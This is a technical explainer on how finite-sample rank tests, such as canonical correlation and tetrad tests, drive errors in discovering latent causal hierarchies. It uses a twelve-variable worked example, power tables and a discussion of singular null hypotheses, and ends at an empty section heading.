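# Finite-sample rank testing and error propagation in the discovery of latent hierarchies

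## The decisions a hierarchy search makes from data

Latent hierarchy discovery is a branch of causal discovery, the field that tries to infer causes from data. Its methods take measurements of many variables and reconstruct a layered graph of the unmeasured causes behind them. In psychology, the classic application, researchers cannot measure traits such as anxiety or impulsiveness directly, so they infer them from correlations among the answers to many survey questions. In a hierarchy, those traits have unmeasured causes of their own. The methods can take any table with many samples of many variables as input, such as the activations of a neural network.

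An *observed variable*, written X, is one that the researcher measures in every sample. A *latent variable*, written L, is an unmeasured variable that influences others in the model. If an arrow in the graph runs from L1 to X1, L1 is a parent of X1 and X1 is a child of L1. A *pure child* of a latent variable has no other parents, and a pure child of a set of latent variables has no parents outside the set.

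*Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* (Huang et al., 2022) presents a search algorithm for hierarchies in which every variable is a weighted sum of its latent parents plus independent noise, and the researcher observes only the bottom layer. The paper proves that the algorithm finds the right structure as the number of samples grows without limit. On a finite sample, the algorithm makes a long series of yes-or-no decisions, each based on a statistical test that can be wrong.

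### A small hierarchy and its correlations

In this example, a root L0 has four latent children, L1 to L4. Each of these has three observed children: X1 to X3 belong to L1, X4 to X6 to L2, X7 to X9 to L3, and X10 to X12 to L4. All variables have variance 1, so the covariance of two variables (the average product of their deviations from their means) equals their correlation. Each observed variable has correlation a with its parent, and each middle latent has correlation g with the root. Both a and g lie strictly between 0 and 1.

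Every other correlation follows from an old rule, Wright's method of path analysis, which Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma (2010), in *Trek separation for Gaussian graphical models*, restate in modern terms. Find each route that climbs from one variable to a common source and then descends to the other, multiply the coefficients along it, and add up the routes. (The source's variance also enters the product, but here it is 1.) This graph is a tree, so each pair of variables has only one route:

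- X1 to X2 goes up to L1 and down again, which gives a · a = a².
- X1 to X4 goes up through L1 to L0 and down through L2, which gives a · g · g · a = a²g².

So two observed variables have correlation a² if they share a parent and a²g² if they don't. If a = 0.8 and g = 0.7, these correlations are 0.64 and about 0.31. The researcher can't observe L0 to L4 and has only a 12-by-12 table of noisy estimates of these two correlations.

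The search looks at *cross-covariance blocks* of that table, each of which holds the covariances between one set of variables and another. The rank of a block is the largest number of linearly independent rows it contains. In the block for {X1, X2} against the remaining ten variables, both rows have a² under X3 and a²g² everywhere else, so the rank is 1. If X2 followed L1 half as strongly, its row would be half the row for X1, and the rank would still be 1. The rows are proportional because X1 and X2 are related to the other variables only through L1.

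Now put X1 together with X4, which has a different parent:

| | X2, X3 | X5, X6 | X7 to X12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | a² | a²g² | a²g² |
| X4 | a²g² | a² | a²g² |

These rows are not proportional. The 2-by-2 determinant from columns X2 and X5 is a⁴ − a⁴g⁴ = a⁴(1 − g⁴), which is positive whenever g is below 1, so the block has rank 2.

It matters that the comparison includes *all* the other variables. Against X7 to X12 alone, every entry in both rows is a²g², so {X1, X4} would pass for siblings. Older methods work with four variables at a time, which can be split into two pairs in three ways. Each split gives an equation, called a vanishing tetrad, that holds when the matching 2-by-2 block has rank 1. According to *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012), four children of one latent variable satisfy all three equations, while two children each of two latents, such as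 X1, X2, X4 and X5, satisfy exactly one. But three children of one latent plus one child of another also satisfy all three, however the latents are related. The quartet X1, X2, X3, X4 therefore looks just like four siblings, and only further variables such as X5 can show that X4 has a different parent.

### Rank as a count of latent variables

In hierarchies that meet the conditions of Huang and colleagues, the rank of the block between two groups of observed variables equals the size of the smallest set of latent variables that separates the groups, provided each group has more members than that set. Roughly, a set separates two groups when every path of shared influence between them passes through a member of the set. In the example, L1 alone separates {X1, X2} from everything else, while separating {X1, X4} from the rest takes both L1 and L2. The rule is a special case of a theorem by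 Sullivant and colleagues. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (Dai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes rank as measuring the "dimensional bottleneck" of the dependence.

The more familiar conditional independence tests can't supply this information. They check whether two variables become independent when a third is held fixed, and L1 can't be held fixed because it isn't measured. No conditional independence holds among four children of one latent variable, so, as Dai and colleagues point out, those tests cannot distinguish the one-latent model from a graph in which the four observed variables are all directly connected. The low ranks rule out the fully connected graph.

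Half of the rule is plain algebra: a separating set of size r forces the rank down to r or below, whatever the coefficients. The other half, that the rank is never lower than the graph requires, needs an assumption. *Rank faithfulness* says that every low rank in the data is forced by the graph and is not a coincidence of parameter values. Coincidences are easy to construct. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, give one for ordinary correlations, in which X influences Z both directly and through Y:

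Y = αX + noise, and Z = βY − αβX + noise.

The direct effect exactly cancels the indirect one, so X and Z are uncorrelated although an arrow joins them. The usual defense of faithfulness is that such exact cancellations are infinitely rare. Spirtes (2013), in *Calculation of Entailed Rank Constraints in Partially Non-Linear and Cyclic Models*, shows that the parameter values that produce an accidental low rank have measure zero, so coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of taking those values.

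That defense covers exact coincidences but does little to rule out near ones. The running example has only one route between any two variables, so nothing can cancel, yet a⁴(1 − g⁴) can still be tiny. It is about 0.31 for a = 0.8 and g = 0.7, but only about 0.012 for a = 0.5 and g = 0.95, because siblings then correlate 0.25 and non-siblings about 0.23. Spirtes warns that when the determinants are this close to zero, a search may be wrong with high probability unless the sample is unrealistically large. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) studied how common near-violations are for partial correlations (correlations that remain after adjusting for other variables) in graphs without latent variables. They found that the region of near-violations is surprisingly large even for sparse graphs with ten variables. Their volumes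 don't carry over to ranks, but the same geometry probably causes trouble there too.

Spirtes proved that the upper bound on the rank holds even when relations among the latents are nonlinear or cyclic, as long as the model is linear from the separating latents down to the observed variables. For {X1, X2}, only the arrows out of L1 need to be linear. Selective sampling, however, can produce the same low rank as a latent variable. Dai and colleagues simulated four independent variables and kept only the samples in which a weighted sum of the four fell between 3 and 10. The remaining data showed the same three rank-1 blocks as four children of a single latent. So even a correct finding of low rank supports a latent parent only if the samples were not selected in a similar way.

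### From tests to a graph

A *rank test* is a statistical test of the null hypothesis that a block has rank at most r. It works from the estimated canonical correlations, which are correlations between paired linear combinations of the two sets of variables, each pair uncorrelated with the others. The number of nonzero ones equals the rank. Given such a test, the search builds the hierarchy from the bottom up:

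1. Test small groups of variables, each against all the others, for rank at most k, starting with k = 1.
2. Group the variables that pass, merging groups that share a member. The result is a *cluster*, a set of variables that the algorithm places under the same latent parent or parents.
3. Add k latent variables to the graph as parents of the cluster.
4. Replace the cluster by its new parents in the list of variables still to be explained.
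5. Repeat with the new list. If no group passes, raise k by one, and stop when no more clusters turn up.

In the running example, the search tests 66 pairs in the first round. Twelve are true sibling pairs, three in each family, and the other 54 are not. If the test classifies all 66 correctly, the search merges {X1, X2}, {X1, X3} and {X2, X3} into one cluster, does the same for the other families, and replaces the twelve observed variables with L1 to L4.

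The second round has to test latent variables, for which there are no data. The algorithm uses *surrogates*, observed descendants that stand in for a latent variable in a test. To compare {L1, L2} with {L3, L4}, it takes the block of X1 to X6 against X7 to X12. All 36 entries are a²g², the rank is 1, and the same holds for the other two ways of splitting the four latents into pairs. They become one cluster under a single parent, which is L0. (The same block was already available in the first round, and a search that accepted it then would have put all six variables under one parent. Huang and colleagues therefore define their basic groups as ones with no smaller low-rank group inside.)

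This works only if each latent variable has enough neighbors. Huang and colleagues require a set of k latents to have at least k + 1 pure children and another k + 1 neighbors. They call such a set a latent atomic cover if it cannot be split into smaller sets that also meet the condition. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the idea in a wider setting where observed variables may also cause latent ones, and *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) still treats the atomic cover as the smallest structure that ranks can identify. Each latent variable in the running example has exactly four neighbors, the minimum for k = 1.

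Written out as yes-or-no decisions, the search has to settle the following:

- whether the block between a candidate group and all the other variables has rank at most k;
- whether to stop at the current k or try a larger one, which fixes the number of latent parents;
- whether two groups overlap and so belong in one cluster;
- whether the new parents themselves form a low-rank group, judged through their surrogates;
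- whether, in a later pass over the finished clusters, an edge between two latents stays or goes, and which way some of the arrows point.

A hierarchy search makes most of its decisions with a rank test, and the rest follow mechanically from the test results. *Score-based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Linear Causal Models* (2025) notes that searches of this type check one constraint at each step, using a single test.

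Low rank is the null hypothesis of that test, so **a cluster forms when the test fails to reject**. The *size* of a test is the probability that it rejects a true null hypothesis, and its *power* is the probability that it rejects a false one. The researcher sets the size, at 5% for example, which limits how often the test rejects a true pair of siblings. Rejecting a rank constraint that holds can cause a *false split*, in which a true cluster is not formed. The opposite error is a *false merge*, in which variables with different parents end up in one cluster because a test failed to detect the extra rank. Only power protects against false merges, and it depends on the sample size and on the unknown a and g.

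If the sample is so small that the test rejects nothing, all 66 pairs pass, the overlapping groups merge, and the output is twelve variables under a single latent parent. The researcher could not tell from the graph alone that it reflects a lack of data.

### What an asymptotic guarantee covers

An *asymptotic guarantee* is a theorem that the output is correct in the limit of infinite sample size. Huang and colleagues prove one assuming the linear model, the conditions on the graph and rank faithfulness. In that limit, the search recovers the correct Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that can't be distinguished by the available constraints. In the running example, it finds the right clusters and connections but can't determine that L0 is the root, because reversing the arrow between L0 and L1 would leave every rank unchanged.

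The word "limit" hides a distinction that Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, make precise. For a graph search it amounts to this:

- *Pointwise consistency*: for every distribution P that the assumptions allow, the probability of a wrong graph goes to 0 as the sample size n grows.
- *Uniform consistency*: the largest such probability, taken over all allowed P at once, goes to 0 as n grows.

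Under pointwise consistency, the sample size that suffices may differ from one P to the next, with no upper limit. In the running example, some n is large enough for any given a and g. But for any fixed n, even a million, there is a g so close to 1 that the test rejects rank 1 for {X1, X4} hardly more often than if X1 and X4 were siblings. The error bound depends on g, which the researcher doesn't know. Pointwise consistency also requires the size of the test to shrink toward zero as n grows, since a test held at 5% rejects true constraints 5% of the time however much data there is.

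Uniform consistency, the stronger property, cannot be proved from faithfulness alone. Zhang and Spirtes cite a proof by Robins and colleagues that uniformly consistent causal inference is impossible under the standard assumptions when the time order is unknown or latent common causes may be present. Zhang and Spirtes instead assume strong faithfulness, which requires every partial correlation that the graph does not force to zero to exceed some fixed threshold. This assumption restores uniform consistency for graphs without latent variables, but it excludes the near-violations that Uhler and colleagues found to be plentiful.

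*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) goes further and argues that pointwise consistency is a poor guide to an algorithm's quality. The setting is again graphs without latent variables, where many algorithms search for the graph with the best statistical score. Any procedure can be combined with a consistent algorithm by running both and returning whichever graph scores better. The combination is pointwise consistent, even if the added procedure is worthless. The argument doesn't transfer directly to a search built on rank tests, but it shows how little pointwise consistency constrains an algorithm's behavior on a real sample.

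All these theorems also assume that the tests give correct results. Averin and colleagues list "correct statistical decisions" as a separate assumption of causal discovery, alongside faithfulness, and call it "an idealization that no real test achieves". They consider it arguably the most fragile of the standard assumptions in practice. It is also the one researchers can do something about, by choosing the test, the significance level and the sample size.

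## Testing the rank of a cross-covariance block

Sampling noise disturbs every entry of a covariance block, so a block with low rank in the population almost never has low rank in a sample. For example, the estimated rows for two true siblings are never quite proportional. A rank test checks whether the departure from proportionality is larger than noise alone would produce. Hierarchy searches usually use canonical correlations for this test, a method that *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* takes from a standard textbook of multivariate statistics.

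### From covariances to canonical correlations

Take a set A of p variables and a set B of q variables, measured together in N samples. The calculation has three steps:

1. Whiten each set. This means replacing the variables in A by p linear combinations that have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other, and doing the same for B.
2. Compute the block of correlations between the two whitened sets. In matrix notation it is Σ_A^(−1/2) Σ_AB Σ_B^(−1/2), where Σ_AB is the original cross-covariance block and Σ_A and Σ_B are the covariance matrices within each set.
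3. Take the singular values of that block, from largest to smallest. These are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, and there are min(p, q) of them.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, and whitening leaves the rank unchanged because it is invertible. The singular values of the whitened block are the canonical correlations, which always lie between 0 and 1 and, unlike the singular values of the raw block, do not depend on the units of measurement.

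For {X1, X4} against {X2, X5} in the running example, symmetry makes the whitening easy. The sum X1 + X4 is uncorrelated with the difference X1 − X4, and the same goes for X2 and X5. The two sums correlate only with each other, and so do the two differences. Dividing each covariance by the matching variance gives

ρ₁ = (a² + a²g²) / (1 + a²g²) and ρ₂ = (a² − a²g²) / (1 − a²g²).

The first canonical correlation reflects what all four variables have in common. The second measures how well the difference between X1 and X4 predicts the difference between X2 and X5. If L1 and L2 were the same variable (g = 1), those differences would contain only independent noise and ρ₂ would be 0. With a = 0.8 and g = 0.7, the correlations are about 0.726 and 0.476, both nonzero, so the rank is 2.

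On real data, counting the nonzero values doesn't work, because noise makes all of them positive. In *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support*, Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016) simulated two sets of 20 variables whose only nonzero canonical correlations were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Even with 200 samples, ten times the number of variables in each set, the estimates from the fourth onward were so inflated that inspecting them would not reveal how many correlations were truly nonzero. When there are fewer samples than variables in the two sets combined, some estimates equal exactly 1 regardless of the true correlations.

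### The statistic and its degrees of freedom

Write ρ̂ᵢ for the i-th canonical correlation estimated from the sample. To test the null hypothesis that the rank is at most r, compute

T = −(N − (p + q + 3)/2) × Σ ln(1 − ρ̂ᵢ²), where the sum runs from i = r + 1 to min(p, q).

T omits the r largest correlations because they can be nonzero under the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the remaining ones differ from zero only by noise, so T is small. It then approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (p − r)(q − r) degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of that many squared independent standard normal variables. The test rejects the hypothesis if T exceeds the 95th percentile of this distribution.

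The logarithms come from comparing two models for normally distributed data, one that restricts the block to rank r and one that leaves it free. Song and colleagues show that the log of the two models' likelihood ratio depends only on the leftover canonical correlations. The degrees of freedom equal the number of parameters that the restriction removes. A free p-by-q block has pq parameters and a block of rank r has r(p + q − r), so the difference is (p − r)(q − r). (Song and colleagues work with complex-valued data, which doubles every count.) For a 2-by-2 block and r = 1, the difference is 4 − 3 = 1, which corresponds to the single constraint that the determinant is zero.

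The formula is worth checking before it is copied from a paper on causal discovery, because two of them print it differently. Huang and colleagues sum from 1 to max(p, q). The upper limit is harmless if nonexistent correlations count as zero, but starting at 1 includes the r large correlations that the sum should leave out. In the running example with a = 0.8 and g = 0.7, the block of {X1, X2} against {X3, X4} has true rank 1, and its first canonical correlation is about 0.72. At N = 100 that term alone would add about 70 to a statistic whose 5% critical value is 3.84, so the test would reject practically every pair of true siblings.

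*Permutation-Based Rank Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Dong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct sum but prints the degrees of freedom as (p − r + 1)(q − r + 1). For r = 0 this exceeds the number of entries in the block. For the 2-by-2 test of rank 1 it gives 4 instead of 1, which raises the critical value to 9.49 and cuts the true size from 5% to about 0.2%. Both formulas are presumably misprints. In a simulation with continuous data, Dong and colleagues found uniformly distributed p-values for this test, as expected when the test is correct and the null hypothesis is true. (A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed.) With the printed degrees of freedom, the p-values would have clustered near 1.

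The version above has the same range of summation and degrees of freedom as the one in *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods* (Uurtio, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017). The multiplier is Bartlett's small-sample correction, meant to bring the statistic closer to its chi-square approximation. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (Feng, 2026) gives it for r = 0, in the equivalent form N − 1 − (p + q + 1)/2. For larger r, Uurtio and colleagues use Lawley's refinement, which for the 2-by-2 test of rank 1 adds 1/ρ̂₁² to the multiplier N − 3.5. The added term is about 2 when ρ̂₁ is 0.726 and about 15 when it is 0.256, which makes little difference at the sample sizes of interest in each case.

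### Raising r until the test stops rejecting

The estimated rank is the first value of r, counting up from 0, that the test does not reject. If the test rejects every value below min(p, q), the estimate is full rank.

Uurtio and colleagues work through an example with 60 samples, four variables in one set and three in the other. Each variable in the smaller set is a noisy copy of a different variable in the larger one, up to sign, so the true rank is 3. The tests for r = 0, 1 and 2 have 12, 6 and 2 degrees of freedom, with critical values of 26.2, 16.8 and 9.21 at the 1% level. All three statistics are several times larger than their critical values, so the procedure correctly finds rank 3. The case is easy because the smallest estimated canonical correlation is 0.92.

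The running example can be made much harder. Suppose that the sample correlations happened to equal the true ones exactly, so that there is no sampling error to worry about. For {X1, X4} against {X2, X5}, the procedure would give:

| | Canonical correlations | T for r = 0 (critical value 9.49) | T for r = 1 (critical value 3.84) | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8, g = 0.7, N = 100 | 0.726, 0.476 | 97 | 24.7 | 2 |
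| a = 0.4, g = 0.9, N = 2,000 | 0.256, 0.035 | 138 | 2.4 | 1 |

The true rank is 2 in both rows. In the second row, the procedure stops one step early and X1 and X4 look like siblings, even with two thousand samples and perfect estimates. This happens because the second canonical correlation is too small for a test at the 5% level to distinguish from noise.

The procedure overestimates the rank only if it rejects a true null hypothesis, and the probability of that is at most the size of the test. Nothing in the setup limits how often it underestimates the rank, which can happen if it misses a single small correlation. The bound on overestimation also depends on the test's actual size matching its nominal size. *A Note on the Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2020) examines a closely related procedure, which uses a sequence of 5% tests to estimate the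 number of latent factors behind a set of variables. In simulations with one and with three true factors, that procedure began to overestimate the number of factors at about the point where the error rate of the individual test began to rise above 5%.

A hierarchy search goes through the same values in a different order, finishing k = 1 for all groups before trying k = 2. For a pair of variables, it only needs to test k = 1, because a block with two rows can't have a rank above 2. The search also skips r = 0, because the model assumes that a path connects any two variables.

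### The tetrad difference

A vanishing tetrad says that a 2-by-2 determinant, called the tetrad difference, is zero. For {X1, X4} against {X2, X5} it is

D = cov(X1, X2) · cov(X4, X5) − cov(X1, X5) · cov(X4, X2) = a⁴(1 − g⁴).

With a = 0.4 and g = 0.9 it is only about 0.0088. D equals ρ₁ρ₂, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the canonical correlations, times the square root of the product of the determinants of the two within-set covariance matrices, so D is zero exactly when ρ₂ is zero.

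Tests of the tetrad difference are much older than hierarchy search. Wishart proposed one in 1928, which estimates D from the sample, divides it by an estimated standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. The variance formula, as *Data-driven Automated Negative Control Estimation (DANCE)* (2022) gives it, is

σ̂² = [ |S_A| · |S_B| · (N + 1)/(N − 1) − |S| ] / (N − 2),

where |S_A| and |S_B| are the determinants of the two within-set sample covariance matrices and |S| is the determinant of the full 4-by-4 matrix. The formula assumes normally distributed data, as the canonical correlation test does.

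The two tests share a null hypothesis but measure departures from it differently. Wishart's test uses D, which contains both canonical correlations, and relies on the standard error to cancel the influence of the first. The canonical correlation test uses only the second. The difference hardly matters for a block like the one above. With a = 0.4, g = 0.9 and N = 2,000, the true D is about 1.54 standard errors from zero, so Wishart's test rejects about 34% of the time, compared with about 35% for the canonical correlation test.

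Both tests can also be unreliable when the covariances are zero or close to it. According to *Wald tests of singular hypotheses* (2013), the squared and standardized tetrad difference follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom as N grows, unless all four covariances in the tetrad are zero. *The likelihood ratio test for rank in bivariate canonical correlation analysis* (1999) reports the same exception for the canonical correlation test on two pairs of variables, where the standard distribution applies only if the larger canonical correlation is nonzero. No covariance in the running example is exactly zero, but they are all close to zero when a is small, and *Algebraic tests of general Gaussian latent tree models* (2018) reports that the normal approximation is already poor when correlations are merely weak.

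*A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) recounts that Bollen's 1990 test removed the need for normal data and made it possible to test several tetrad differences at once. The test estimates the variance from fourth moments (averages of products of four variables) computed directly from the data, rather than from a formula that holds only for the normal distribution. Bollen and Ting developed the approach further in 1993. *Data-driven Automated Negative Control Estimation (DANCE)* describes these tests as slower to compute and apparently less powerful, and uses Wishart's test in its simulations because that test often works well on large samples even when the data are not normal.

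Testing many tetrads jointly also requires estimating the variances of all the sample tetrads. *Algebraic tests of general Gaussian latent tree models* found this hard to do reliably in larger models and proposed a different estimate of D, which takes the first covariance in each product from one sample and the second from the next. The two samples are independent, so the average of these products is unbiased, and its sampling variability is easier to estimate.

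The main limitation of a single tetrad in a hierarchy search is that its result depends on the choice of partners. There are 45 ways to choose two partners from the ten variables other than X1 and X4. In 17 of them, including {X2, X3} and {X7, X8}, the tetrad difference D is exactly zero. In 24 more, such as {X2, X7}, only one partner is a sibling of X1 or X4, and D shrinks from a⁴(1 − g⁴) to a⁴g²(1 − g²). Only four choices, such as {X2, X5}, include a sibling of X1 and a sibling of X4 and produce the full difference, and a researcher can't identify these four without already knowing the clusters.

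### Power in the running example

Power depends on how far the true ρ₂ pushes the statistic beyond its usual range. With one degree of freedom, T behaves approximately like the square of a normal variable with standard deviation 1 and mean √λ, where

λ = −(N − 3.5) · ln(1 − ρ₂²).

The test rejects at the 5% level if that normal variable is more than 1.96 from zero. For 80% power, its mean √λ must be about 0.84 above 1.96, which makes √λ about 2.80 and λ about 7.85.

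With a = 0.8 and g = 0.7, ρ₂ is 0.476 and each sample adds about 0.256 to λ. To reach 80% power, N − 3.5 must be about 30.6, which means about 34 samples. The approximation is rough at such small sample sizes, so this figure could be off by a few. With a = 0.4 and g = 0.9, ρ₂ is 0.035 and each sample adds only 0.0012. At N = 2,000, λ is about 2.4 and the power is 0.35. Reaching 80% power requires about 6,400 samples.

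These two cases differ in both parameters, so they don't show which one is responsible. The table separates their effects and also gives results for the comparison with all ten remaining variables, which is the test the search runs.

| a | g | ρ₂ against {X2, X5} | Samples for 80% power | ρ₂ against all ten | Samples for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.476 | 34 | 0.554 | 50 |
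| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.252 | 120 | 0.319 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.034 | 6,700 | 0.048 | 6,900 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.089 | 1,000 | 0.120 | 1,100 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.035 | 6,400 | 0.049 | 6,600 |

Halving a from 0.8 to 0.4 increases the required sample more than raising g from 0.7 to 0.9 does. The halving multiplies it by about 30 when g is 0.7 and by about 50 when g is 0.9, because at a = 0.4 each observed variable contains much more noise than signal. Even with good measurements, the required sample is large when the two latent parents are nearly the same variable. It is larger with a = 0.8 and g = 0.99 than with a = 0.4 and g = 0.9. The required sample grows roughly as 1/ρ₂², and ρ₂ is proportional to 1 − g² when g is close to 1, so each halving of 1 − g² roughly quadruples the number of samples.

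This case is common, and it is hard for any hierarchy search. L1 and L2 are siblings, so the more closely they follow their common parent, L0, the more alike they are. A strong connection between the upper layers therefore makes L0 easier to find but the clusters below harder to separate.

### Against all ten remaining variables

Adding variables to the right-hand side has two opposite effects. One is that X3 and X6 reduce the noise. The right-hand combination most correlated with X1 − X4 is now (X2 + X3) − (X5 + X6), which averages over two siblings in each term. With a = 0.4 and g = 0.9, this raises the second canonical correlation from 0.035 to 0.049 and almost doubles each sample's contribution to λ.

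X7 to X12 contribute nothing to that correlation, because each is equally related to X1 and X4. They still count toward the degrees of freedom, which rise from 1 to (2 − 1)(10 − 1) = 9. That raises the critical value from 3.84 to 16.9 and the λ needed for 80% power from 7.85 to about 15.7. In this example, the loss of power from the extra degrees of freedom slightly outweighs the gain. At N = 2,000 the power falls from 0.35 to about 0.26, and the sample size needed for 80% power rises from about 6,400 to 6,600.

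A test against {X2, X3, X5, X6} would do better than either. It has the same second canonical correlation of 0.049 but only three degrees of freedom, so its power at N = 2,000 is about 0.42 and it reaches 80% power with about 4,600 samples. But those four variables are the siblings of X1 and X4, which the search has not yet identified. Selecting variables for their large sample correlations in the same data would also invalidate the critical value, because the selection favors correlations that are large by chance.

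Song and colleagues also found, in a different setting, that surplus dimensions make a shared signal harder to detect. They simulated two sets of 100 variables that shared three correlated signals, with only 50 samples, and first reduced each set to a few principal components (uncorrelated combinations of the variables, chosen for their large variance). With five components per set, the test was likely to reject the hypothesis of only two shared signals. With 15, the chi-square approximation was still usable, but the procedure had a rather high chance of stopping at two. The additional components contained no further shared signal and only made the third one harder to distinguish from noise.

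The full comparison remains the sensible default for a search that starts with no clusters. It avoids the risk of choosing one of the 17 uninformative partner pairs, but has a little less power than a test with the best pair. The loss would be larger in a bigger hierarchy. With 100 observed variables instead of twelve, the same test of {X1, X4} would have 97 degrees of freedom, and most of the new variables would carry no information about whether X1 and X4 are siblings.

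### False merges and false splits

Low power produces false merges, and the rule that overlapping groups belong in one cluster makes this worse. L1 and L2 have three observed children each, which makes nine mixed pairs such as {X1, X4}. If a single one of the nine passes, it overlaps with {X1, X2} on one side and {X4, X5} on the other, and the search joins both families. The chance of a false merge is therefore at least as high as the chance of missing any one particular pair. At 80% power it is at least 20%. With a = 0.4, g = 0.9 and N = 2,000, it is at least 74%, whatever the dependence among the nine tests. (Both figures assume that the true sibling pairs pass, as they usually do.)

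The same rule reduces the effect of errors in the other direction. If the test wrongly rejects {X1, X2} but {X1, X3} and {X2, X3} both pass, the search still puts all three variables in one cluster, because the two passing pairs share X3. The cluster loses a variable only if at least two of the three tests wrongly reject. If the tests were independent and each had a size of 5%, that would happen less than 1% of the time. They are not independent, because they use the same data, but the probability still can't exceed 7.5%.

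False splits become a serious problem when the test rejects far more often than its nominal 5%, for instance because the chi-square approximation is inaccurate. If two of the three pairs in a family fail, the search finds a cluster of two and leaves the third variable without a parent. If all three fail, it finds no cluster at k = 1 and may later try to fit the same variables with two latent parents instead of one.

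A researcher can recognize only some of these errors from the output. A search that rejects too often leaves many variables unclustered or needs implausibly large sets of latent parents. A false merge produces neither sign, and the p-value is little help in detecting it. In the example with perfect estimates and N = 2,000, T is 2.4 and the p-value is about 0.12, which would be ordinary for a pair of true siblings.

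## When the rank test's error rates are wrong

The chi-square distribution of T is an approximation that assumes a true rank of exactly r, normally distributed data, independent samples, and many more samples than variables. If one of these assumptions fails, a test with a nominal size of 5% may reject true constraints 0.4% or 90% of the time, and this cannot be seen from the p-value. Too many rejections lead to false splits, and too few lead to false merges.

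### A true rank below the tested one

The null hypothesis allows any rank up to r, but the chi-square distribution is derived for a rank of exactly r. Suppose all four correlations in a 2-by-2 block are zero, so the rank is 0, and a researcher tests r = 1. With normal data, the whitened sample block multiplied by √N behaves like a matrix of four independent standard normal numbers, and T is close to the square of its smaller singular value. The 5% critical value of 3.84 is appropriate when one singular value is large and only the other is due to noise. Here both are due to noise, so T exceeds 3.84 only about 0.35% of the time.

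The test's chi-square distribution depends on the surface formed by blocks with determinant zero looking flat at close range. It does almost everywhere, but at the all-zero block the surface narrows to a point, which is a *singularity*. Drton (2009), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Singularities*, shows that singularities can make a test reject too rarely or too often, using simpler hypotheses in which the mean of two normal variables lies on a curve. If the true mean is a point where the curve crosses itself, the statistic behaves like the smaller of two independent chi-square variables, and a nominal 5% test rejects 0.25% of the time. At a sharp cusp, the same test rejects about 9.8% of the time. Drton also warns that close to a singularity, the chi-square approximation may need a very large sample.

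That warning matters more than the exact case, because the hierarchy model rules out correlations of exactly zero but allows very small ones. An earlier mistake can still lead to an exactly singular null. If the search wrongly rejects three siblings at k = 1, they stay in the list, and at k = 2 the search tests a block whose true rank is 1.

Chen and Fang (2018) report in *Improved Inference on the Rank of a Matrix* that most rank tests in the literature were designed for a rank of exactly r. They apply a widely used test of r = 1 to the all-zero 2-by-2 matrix, whose rank is 0. The test rejects too rarely if the four estimation errors are independent with equal variances, and too often under another error pattern they construct. Independent normal samples produce the first pattern after whitening, so the canonical correlation test rejects too rarely in that case. Non-normal or dependent samples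 can produce other patterns.

Testing r = 0, 1, 2, and so on in sequence controls the test's size but can be very conservative. Chen and Fang simulated a 6-by-6 matrix with 1,000 samples and tested whether its rank was at most 5. When the true rank was 5, the sequence of tests rejected 5% of the time, as intended. When the true rank was lower, it almost never rejected. It also rejected well under 5% of the time when the matrix had full rank but was close to a matrix of rank below 5.

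Their repair is to estimate how many singular values are really nonzero and to build the critical value around that estimate:

1. Count the singular values above a threshold that shrinks as N grows.
2. Resample the data with replacement many times (a bootstrap) and record how far the matrix moves each time.
3. Keep only the part of that movement that affects the singular values counted as zero, and compute the test statistic from it.
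4. Use the 95th percentile of these values as the critical value.

A two-step version reserves part of the 5% allowed error rate for the chance that the count is wrong. In the 2-by-2 simulations, the new tests' false rejection rates stayed within the intended level under both error patterns. *Implementing an Improved Test of Matrix Rank in Stata* (Chen and Fang, 2021) provides a command for the two-step version, but only for instrumental variable regression.

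Sturma, Drton and Leung (2022), in *Testing Many and Possibly Singular Polynomial Constraints*, solve the problem differently for tetrads. Any two samples give an unbiased estimate of a tetrad difference, and averaging over all pairs gives almost exactly the usual estimate. Near a singularity, the main source of variation in that average vanishes, so the normal approximation fails. Sturma and colleagues therefore average over a random subset of the pairs, with about twice as many pairs as samples. The random choice adds variation that never vanishes, so the approximation holds everywhere. Their test statistic is the largest standardized tetrad, and they bootstrap its critical value.

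They compared this test with the likelihood ratio test on 15 children of one latent variable, with 500 samples and 2,730 tetrads. When all correlations were moderate, the likelihood ratio test was the better choice. When only one pair of variables was strongly correlated and the rest were close to zero, the likelihood ratio test rejected the true model very often, while the new test's false rejection rate stayed at its nominal level. But averaging over fewer pairs reduces power. On gene expression data that fit neither test's tree model, the average p-value was about 10⁻¹⁵ for the likelihood ratio test and 0.0011 for the new one.

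A simpler option is to use a critical value that is safe in every case. *Wald tests when restrictions are locally singular* (2013) derives upper bounds proportional to a chi-square variable, which give such values for tests like Wishart's. But these values make the tests more conservative, and *Wald tests of singular hypotheses* finds that some of these tests already reject too rarely at singularities.

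### Rounded answers

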